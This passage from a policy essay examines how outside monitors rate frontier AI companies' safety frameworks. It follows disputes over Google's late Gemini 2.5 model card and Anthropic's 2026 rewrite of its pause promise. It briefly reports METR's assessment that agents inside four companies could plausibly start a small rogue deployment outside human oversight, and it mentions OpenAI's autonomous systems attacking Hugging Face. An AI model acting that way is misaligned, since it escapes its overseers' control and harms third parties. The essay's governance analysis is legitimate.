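*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies, which METR doesn't do. The study was written at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and scores the same twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equal parts: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible.

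A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, with five levels in between. The standard comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Stelling and colleagues describe it as aspirational. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

No company did well by that standard. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere the lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54%. That is a more useful benchmark than the full standard, because a company can reasonably say that AI is too young for nuclear-grade rules, but it is harder to say that about provisions a competitor has already written down.

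The companies scored lowest on measures that would help outsiders hold them to their commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The phrase "as appropriate", which loosened much of the Seoul text, also appears in the frameworks, including in passages on pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the language often makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. The Seoul footnote on assessing breaches of thresholds doesn't specify who should be able to assess them. If the signatories meant outsiders, this difficulty bears on whether companies complied with the pledges, as well as on how they drafted their frameworks.

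The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, reviewed the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in each area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts agreed.

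The table puts the results side by side. A dash means that the monitor did not score the company.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to 2024 | Stelling and colleagues, framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, overall, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
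| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | F | F |

Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible, because the first measures whether a company has acted on a promise and the second measures how its plans compare with those of a nuclear operator. The rankings vary less than the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, which is some evidence that the raters are measuring something real.

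But this reassurance is weaker than it looks. The institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same headings as SaferAI's four parts, so the two assessments share a design. Lower in the rankings, the order depends a good deal on the rater. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models threats. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, used a broader set of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

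The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose policies had covered both halves of the Seoul promise the previous December. The index doesn't grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

### What the scores miss

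Companies wrote nearly all of this evidence about themselves. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate careful firms that say little and overrate firms that promise much but do little. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The White House researchers had the same difficulty and excluded press reports and leaks. This is fair to the companies because it judges them all on the same kind of evidence, but it also lets them influence their scores by choosing what to publish.

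The criteria can also reward a badly designed process. A company gets credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, and for promising an outside audit even if it picks an undemanding auditor. A rater would need the company's internal documents and test results to detect these flaws.

Companies also revise their policies faster than raters can assess them. Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. Companies are allowed to revise their frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened a commitment without clear justification. If a company doesn't log its changes, only someone who saved the old version will notice them.

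Raters also choose what to measure, and some of their choices are open to question. The index's indicators for voluntary commitments include the Seoul pledge, whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which is one of the institute's own projects. Anyone who thinks that statement is mistaken will see the last indicator as a test of opinions rather than safety.

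The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five in the ranking. Companies that take more care may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also earned credit in itself and gave the reviewers more information that could raise a grade. We can't tell from the grades which effect was larger. Z.ai, for example, got a D- for safety frameworks although it has published none, and the reviewers explain that its rating largely reflects Chinese regulation.

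SaferAI has a more awkward connection, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI staff then ranked third of twelve, above Google and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Advice from SaferAI may make a framework better, but it certainly makes the framework more likely to contain what SaferAI looks for.

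The New Delhi commitments have had less scrutiny. The index includes Seoul, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its indicators, but not New Delhi, and the other assessments were finished before that summit. It is also too early to judge the commitments, because the companies' findings on AI use are not due until the Geneva summit. Monitors will then be able to check easily which companies published something, but will find it much harder to judge whether the figures are representative, because the companies hold the data on use.

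### Willing monitors without powers

In orchestration theory, orchestration typically fails when a third party shares the governor's goal but can't achieve it. The monitors are willing. The institute's seven reviewers volunteered, and METR was writing about safety frameworks before any government asked companies for one. The monitors are also capable in the ordinary sense. SaferAI's team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining its scores, and METR has staff who can test advanced models.

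The monitors have no right to see what a company wants to keep private and no power to act on what they find.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it needs from companies | What it can do about a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House researchers | Companies' own public documents | Publication | Withhold a point and say why |
| SaferAI | Published frameworks | Publication | Give a low score, with reasons |
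| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence and a survey | Publication and, ideally, answers | Give a failing grade and attract press coverage |
| METR, as a tracker | Published frameworks | Publication | List the company as having none |
| METR, as an assessor | Internal models and confidential information | Consent, models, staff time and free use of models | Publish its conclusions, within limits on confidential details |

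The last row is different because METR had information from inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

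No one could have reached that conclusion by reading published frameworks. But the exercise tested risk and did not assess whether the four companies had kept their Seoul pledges. The companies also set some of the terms. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without public notice. It could also have that information removed or made anonymous. The report names four participants, but a reader couldn't have known if a fifth had started and left.

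METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stands by its conclusions. Unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

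Money is less of a problem for METR than access. METR is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and individuals, and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models for its research, engineering and evaluations, and a company could stop providing this at any time.

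Staffing is a further constraint. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those companies, so METR has to compete with the companies for talent.

METR's donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. So a government that convened the Seoul summit materially supports one of the monitors. METR doesn't describe this money as payment for checking the pledges, and the support isn't orchestration unless a government asked METR to check them. But a government that wanted to enlist a monitor could build on these existing ties.

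The other weakness is what happens after a bad result. The institute says it wants its index to create reputational pressure, and the July edition did get attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative. Some evidence suggests that ratings help in the long run. The White House researchers cite a study, based on internal documents and interviews, which found that the scores in an older index of technology and telecoms companies gave social movements information they could use.

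The evidence for AI is thinner. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but nobody has shown that the grades contributed to either change. Five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that the law influenced them at least as much as the raters did. Bad publicity did not stop four of the best-known developers from weakening their promises to pause.

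### Four routes to capture

Abbott and colleagues, in their article on the RIT model, discuss how intermediaries make new kinds of capture possible. With only two parties, the usual fear is that a firm will improperly influence its regulator. An intermediary gives the firm someone else to influence, and the regulator and intermediary may also influence each other. These three roles therefore allow four routes to capture, and the monitors are exposed to all of them to some degree.

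A target can capture the regulator and get a weak rule. It then has little need to influence the monitor, because even an honest monitor will report that it complied. The Seoul companies write their own thresholds, so they hardly needed to capture anyone. Stelling and colleagues point out that several of them measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the group lower standards together while each company follows its own written commitments. The pause pledges that now depend on rivals' behaviour carry the same risk.

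A target can also capture the intermediary. This familiarly happens through fees, because a client can replace its auditor, and METR's refusal of company money is a good defence against that. Access is harder to refuse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of an Anthropic risk report that relies substantially on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review of the report and answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR tries to mark where non-public evidence affected its conclusions. A company that gives this much help can influence the assessor without threatening it, because the assessor knows that its next assessment depends on being invited back.

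Whether this counts as capture depends on how far it has gone. METR has admitted making limited concessions in what it left out and what it didn't contest. It still published the finding, presumably unwelcome to the companies, that agents inside four of them might plausibly escape human control on a small scale. An evaluator controlled by a company would not have published that finding or the list of concessions. A monitor that made similar concessions without disclosing them would be a greater worry, because its report would seem less compromised than METR's.

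On the third route, the intermediary shapes the rule to suit its own aims. METR says it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies, and it now compares the policies, publishes sample drafts and offers to help companies write them. Few organisations understand the subject better, but METR is unlikely to be the first to conclude that such policies are the wrong tool. The Future of Life Institute is more openly an advocate. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which it advertises next to its notice, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Failing grades for voluntary efforts help make the case for a law. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the reviewers are independent experts, but a company that gets an F can easily dismiss it as advocacy.

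Finally, the regulator can capture the intermediary. A government that announced a pledge as a historic first would rather not hear that it failed, and it may be paying some of the people who could report the failure. There is no sign that British money has affected METR's work. The risk of capture would grow if ministers hired a monitor to report on their own summit, because the government would want credit for the pledge, companies would want credit for keeping it, and both would prefer a favourable report.

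### The advantages of being unofficial

Lack of official backing may give a monitor more independence and legitimacy, two of the capacities that Abbott and colleagues say make an intermediary useful. The Future of Life Institute could fail an American, a Chinese and a French company in the same table. If a British or American state institute did so, it would be making a diplomatic statement, and the companies would probably treat it as one. METR makes a similar argument about money, calling independent funding crucial to pursuing the research it thinks most promising and part of how it keeps its findings accurate.

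Like the independent central bank in the theorists' example, a monitor is more believable if it doesn't have to clear its findings with a technology ministry. An unofficial monitor can also start work without waiting for twenty companies or half a dozen home governments to agree on its mandate.

The comparison is limited because a central bank has legal powers as well as independence. The monitors are independent because nobody appointed them, which also means that no company has to give them access. SaferAI and the White House researchers didn't need companies' permission, but they could assess only what companies had chosen to publish. METR got much more access and accepted restrictions in return.

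Being unofficial therefore protects a monitor from governments much better than from companies. A legal right of entry, which some proposals for embedded evaluators and statutory auditors would provide, might make the assessor less dependent on the firm but more dependent on the state. That would be a bad exchange for a monitor that only reads published documents, since it can already publish what it likes. It looks better for METR, which tentatively plans another round of assessments in late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. As things stand, METR will have to negotiate those standards with the companies it assesses.

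## What happens when a pledge appears to be broken

An accusation that a company broke a pledge is more serious than a low grade from SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute, because somebody has to decide whether the accusation is true. Two cases since the Seoul summit are documented well enough to follow step by step. In March 2025 Google released a leading model without a safety report, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its promise to stop if it could not make a model safe.

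### An actor and a forum

Sunak said that the Seoul pledges would ensure accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined that word in 2007 more strictly than politicians tend to use it. He described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answering to a parliament is the standard example. Publishing a report does not meet this definition on its own, because there may be no forum whose job is to read it.

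Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane wrote in 2005 that holding powerful actors to account in international politics requires standards, information about whether the actors have met them, and sanctions if they have not. This list is a useful addition to Bovens's definition because a forum can exist and still lack one of the three.

The Seoul text sets standards, though the companies write the most important ones themselves, and it commits them to publishing some information. It includes no sanctions for breaking a commitment. The unnamed "appointed body" might have become a forum, but the text gives it no power to question or judge anyone.

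### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it, though Google labelled it experimental. The company published no model card with it.

On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent violation of Google's promises. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer their question about whether the British or American safety institute had examined the model. The question was natural because Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

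*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the card appeared about three weeks after the release and was six pages long. One AI governance expert called it "meager". Google said in May that a more detailed report would come with the final version, and a longer document seems to have followed in late June.

By then the subject had been raised in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of one exchange, includes a written question of 24 June on whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about compliance. On 2 July he was asked for his assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third question, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was what he was doing to help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments.

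Feryal Clark, a junior minister, had answered all three by 7 July. She wrote that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the AI Security Institute was talking to all the major developers about how they implemented their safety frameworks. She also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published. She did not say whether Google had complied, and Parallel Parliament's copy of the second exchange shows that she answered the request for an assessment in the same words as the request for discussions.

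The answer indicates that the institute was talking to companies about the frameworks they had promised at Seoul, which is closer to monitoring the pledges than its published mandate suggests. But the discussions were private, and Clark did not report any conclusion from them.

Clark was a minister in the Labour government that took office in July 2024. Labour had promised in opposition to pass a law on the most powerful models, but a year into office Clark was relying on companies to keep a pledge that the previous government had obtained.

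On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the release "a troubling breach of trust". The group's volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by publication, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They come from more than ten parties, but the 14 MPs are far short of a majority in the 650-seat House of Commons.

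Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. A spokesperson told Nolan that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, though a reader could easily take the spokesperson's statement to mean that the institute had tested it before release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

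### What Google had promised at Seoul

The table sets the main complaints beside the wording in AGORA's copy of the commitments.

| Complaint | Seoul wording | Google's answer | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It released the model without a safety report | Companies affirm that they will "publicly report" capabilities and limitations; no deadline | A report was forthcoming; a short card followed | Late, but the text sets no date |
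| It would not say whether governments had tested the model | Companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks (VIII) | No answer in April; confirmation in August | The nearest to a clear breach |
| It did not show that outsiders had tested the model before release | Companies will assess risks before deployment, and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (I) | It tested the model before release; the UK institute received it afterwards | No breach shown, because outside testing is optional |
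| It treated a public release as experimental | No definition of "deploy" | The fuller report would come with the final version | Depends on the definition |

The complaint about government testing is the strongest. Commitment VIII requires very little, but Google did not tell journalists in April whether governments had tested the model, and it did not confirm the British institute's involvement to them until late August.

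It seems fair to say that Google breached commitment VIII, though the breach was small and Google eventually put it right. Google's best defence is that the commitment doesn't say when a company must explain itself, or whether it must do so for each model, so a general account of how Google uses outside testers might be enough. This reading is possible, but such an account is not much of an explanation if the public can't tell from it whether any government had examined the company's leading model.

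The missing card attracted more attention, but Google's position is better than it looks because the Seoul signatories had set themselves no deadline, although three weeks is a long time when the public is already using a model. The White House pledge of 2023 was more exact about what to publish. By Nolan and Kahn's account, it covered all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, and said that the reports should include the safety evaluations. The stronger case against Google over the card therefore rests on a promise to the previous American administration. President Trump had since rescinded his predecessor's order on AI and signalled lighter regulation.

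The letter's complaint about testing treats two parts of commitment I as one. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, but they did not promise to use outside evaluators. Google also had no obligation to the British institute under the Seoul text, because Google's home government is that of the United States. Most of the people pressing Google were in Britain, which therefore had no special claim to the company's confidential information.

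The last complaint depends entirely on the meaning of "deployment". PauseAI UK argues that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. This is the ordinary meaning, and a promise to assess risks before deployment would be nearly worthless if a company could open the model to everyone first. But the signatories never agreed on a definition, and nobody is responsible for supplying one.

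OpenAI used similar room for interpretation that spring. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that this was "not a frontier model", since some of its other models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI may well have been right, although it was judging its own compliance.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

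Google was late with a document, but Anthropic's change in February 2026 concerned the most demanding Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds.

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy of September 2023 was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, set out the steps. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If these were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at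 least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it "helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy's introduction no longer mentions Seoul.

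Not much changes for amateurs who want help with a biological weapon, because Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. The change matters most for what the policy calls "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The working test is whether a model could make two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, happen in one year.

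| | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the company holds back | Safeguards cannot keep risks below its thresholds | A model needs safeguards that are not ready, and interim measures are inadequate | Anthropic has a significant lead in highly capable models, or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| What it does | Neither develops nor deploys the model | Withdraws the model or deletes its weights; pauses training of comparable models | Delays development and deployment as needed |
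| Whether competitors matter | The text does not mention them | In a footnote | In the main commitment |
| Who decides | The company | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The same two, with board and trust approval if the case depends heavily on comparison with competitors |

Anthropic has therefore not promised to wait if a careless competitor is level with it or close behind. Under the 2025 footnote, Anthropic might already lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 version made this exception the general rule.

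### Whether the change broke the Seoul promise

The case against Anthropic rests on commitment IV, under which a company goes ahead only if the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. Neither the commitment nor the UK government's 2024 announcement of it makes an exception for what competitors do. A policy that might let Anthropic go ahead because a competitor is doing so therefore does not contain the process Anthropic promised to publish.

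Anthropic can answer this well from the pledge's wording, though. The provision on evolving approaches covers paragraphs I to VIII, including paragraph IV, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. Anthropic also met the provision's conditions by publishing the change and the reasons for it. Signatories may define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, so Anthropic could argue that it should count only the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already cause.

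On a stricter reading, companies may change how they keep risk within their thresholds but not whether they do. This reading fits the purpose of the pledge better, because a promise to hold back "in the extreme" is not much use if the company can drop it when the extreme approaches. But the literal text favours Anthropic, and there is no agreed authority to choose between the readings. Anthropic had also changed a plan, which is different from releasing a model it considered too dangerous. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

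Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with the new policy. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

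Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Anthropic deserves some credit for refusing to define the higher safeguards so loosely that it could always comply. But it also says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet some later requirements alone. The Seoul promise it signed in 2024 includes no such caveat. If Anthropic already expected to need governments' help, it should have said so when it signed.

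The change is one of the weakened pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute listed, and it fits the warning from SaferAI's researchers about companies lowering their standards together. Anthropic answers that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The disagreement is largely about whether one company's promise influences the others. Anthropic itself credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. This supports its critics, because other companies could follow a withdrawal in the same way.

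It is unclear whether Britain or South Korea raised the change with Anthropic, and the Seoul text did not require them to. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy involves only its executives, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the board consults.

### Voters, rivals and reasons

Abbott and colleagues describe three views of what makes governance legitimate. On the first, everyone who governs must answer to voters, directly or indirectly. On the second, nobody may exercise authority without constraint. On the third, people must be able to debate decisions openly and learn from one another. Abbott and colleagues had intermediaries in mind, but these views apply equally well to companies that govern themselves.

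The theorists say that delegation satisfies the electoral view because an elected government controls its agent, while orchestration breaks the chain between voters and the intermediary. They add that this chain is often fictitious, especially when it is long. In the Google case, the chain was short and worked as far as the minister. Clark had to reply to members' questions and did so within about a week. The chain ended there because Google owed her no answer.

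In Anthropic's case, hardly any chain connected voters to the company's policy. British voters had no say over a Californian company. American voters had elected a government that, by Anthropic's account, was putting competitiveness first, so a strict believer in electoral control might say the company owed them no pause. But voters hadn't chosen the board that approved the change either.

On the second view, theorists judge orchestration more favourably, because webs of mutual dependence make unilateral and extreme action less likely. Google faced a weak version of such a web, in which journalists, campaigners, parliamentarians and a state institute each had a little influence over it but no power to compel it. Anthropic's case is a bigger problem for this view, because AI companies constrain one another through competition, which discouraged a unilateral pause.

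Anthropic does best on the third view because it published the new text, explained what had failed, and admitted that the change was a departure. Google left a simple question unanswered for months, and Clark's identical replies did not amount to a debate. But deliberation also requires somebody to listen. Under its rules, Anthropic will publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get the reasons only when it is too late to object. It would also be odd to conclude that Anthropic behaved more legitimately because it gave better reasons for weakening a more important promise. Deliberation is a poor test by itself if the company alone decides when discussion ends.

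### What an intermediary would have added

Measured against the two definitions of accountability, both cases have gaps in the same places.

| Part of accountability | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Promises of transparency, without deadlines or a definition of deployment | A promise to hold back, which the provision on evolving approaches may override |
| Information | Came out in pieces over five months | Anthropic published the new text and its reasons together |
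| Forum | Parliament could question ministers, who had no power over Google | A board and a trust, both chosen under the company's own arrangements |
| Judgment | Journalists and parliamentarians alleged a breach; ministers gave no finding | Outside reviewers called it a weakening |
| Consequence | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

An intermediary without the power to fine anyone could still have helped by interpreting the rules. It could have said in April 2025 that a public preview counts as deployment, or in February 2026 that paragraph IV is a commitment, not an approach. Companies might have disagreed, but they would have known the agreed meaning before the next release. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy makes the "judgment calls" on what it means, with the chief executive involved in major decisions.

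The second loss is a duty to report to someone. PauseAI UK asked Google for a timetable for future safety reports because the Seoul text has none. Anthropic now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which is an improvement on Seoul. It also promises an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. But Anthropic decides whether those two conditions are met, and it said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review. It has also promised a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. None of these reviewers has the job of reporting on the Seoul pledge.

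Outsiders also had nowhere to take a complaint. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation, but the policy has no equivalent for members of the public or rival companies. PauseAI's volunteers wrote to their MPs, some of whom signed a letter to Google, which did not have to respond.

Abbott and colleagues use an old distinction between "police patrols", in which a principal monitors its agent itself, and "fire alarms", in which outsiders report trouble. In the Google case, plenty of outsiders reported trouble, but nobody had a duty to respond.

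### How much publicity and Parliament achieved

One could object that all this worked tolerably well without an intermediary. Grant and Keohane themselves include public reputation among the ways of holding the powerful to account. Google did publish a card, then a longer report, and eventually said who had tested the model. Parliamentary questions also put the government's expectation on record, so members can quote it next time.

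The evidence that publicity prompted the card is weak. The card appeared about a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, but Google had promised a report before the article came out. The evidence that the August letter had an effect is stronger. Google had not answered questions about government testing in April, but it answered them as the letter came out, so publicity probably did get the company to release information it would otherwise have withheld.

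The answers took five months, though, and depended on who was asking. Google confirmed to Fortune that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5, and TIME established that the testing happened after the release. An intermediary with a right to answers could have asked in the first week whether the institute had tested the model and when. It could also have said whether Google's conduct was a breach. Clark declined to say, and the letter's signatories could only assert that it was.

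Publicity seems to have been less effective in Anthropic's case. It works best on a company that would rather people didn't know what it has done, but Anthropic announced the change itself and defended it in public, so it had presumably already accepted that there would be some bad headlines.

Publicity also cannot supply the evidence that Anthropic's new promise depends on. The company will delay a highly capable model only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell. Much of that evidence would consist of other companies' unpublished test results and safeguards, which newspapers seldom get and competitors have good reason not to share. A third party with access to several companies could tell each of them whether the others were being careful. METR had that kind of access to four companies in early 2026,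 but it avoided inviting comparisons, partly to keep their cooperation.

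## Arrangements that name an intermediary

In early 2026, METR could examine four AI companies only because all four had agreed. Since then, some companies and governments have given outside bodies a more formal role, and testing has begun on a second version of an older reporting scheme. None of these arrangements is meant to check compliance with the Seoul pledges, though most cover some of the same companies. They differ most in who selects the outside body, who pays it, what it may see, who it reports to and who can dismiss it.

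### Company reports to the OECD

The oldest arrangement grew out of the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries published in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for it. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it finds and manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Thirteen firms said at the launch that they would take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. Twenty organisations reported in the first round.

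The questions are mostly about process. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. It adds that it combines numbers, such as the frequency of flagged outputs, with expert judgement and feedback from stakeholders. A reader learns that the organisation measures something, but not what it found or what result would make it hold back a product. The OECD does not audit the answers, so an inaccurate one will probably go uncorrected unless an outsider knows it is wrong.

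This is still the closest of these arrangements to orchestration. The G7 governments enlisted the OECD, a willing organisation that shares their aims, and their endorsement gives its questionnaire a standing that an NGO's survey would lack. The G7 governments are a minority of the OECD's members, so they can't simply command it, and the OECD can't make a company reply.

Unlike the other bodies, the OECD is also linked to the summits, because the New Delhi signatories may report their progress through its framework. Their pledges therefore have a likely recipient, which the Seoul pledges never had, although the OECD only publishes what companies send it.

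### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. That summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Details of the attack shook the field, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company's evaluators would have "employee-like access".

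The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. This was hard to settle because the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

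Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

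Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

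Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. This is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's assessment earlier in the year, because readers will now at least know when METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

METR's independence is more complicated. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition, since it is a non-profit that refuses company money, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But its free use of the companies' models looks much like operational dependence. Anthropic also chose METR and could presumably choose another evaluator next year.

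Anthropic's arrangement with METR has most of the features of orchestration, because Anthropic enlisted a willing third party with similar aims and supports its work without controlling its conclusions. But neither theory fits neatly, because Anthropic is both the orchestrator and the target. No government asked for METR in particular, and METR isn't required to report to any.

### OpenAI's narrower version

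On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible partners with valuable work to do but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September.

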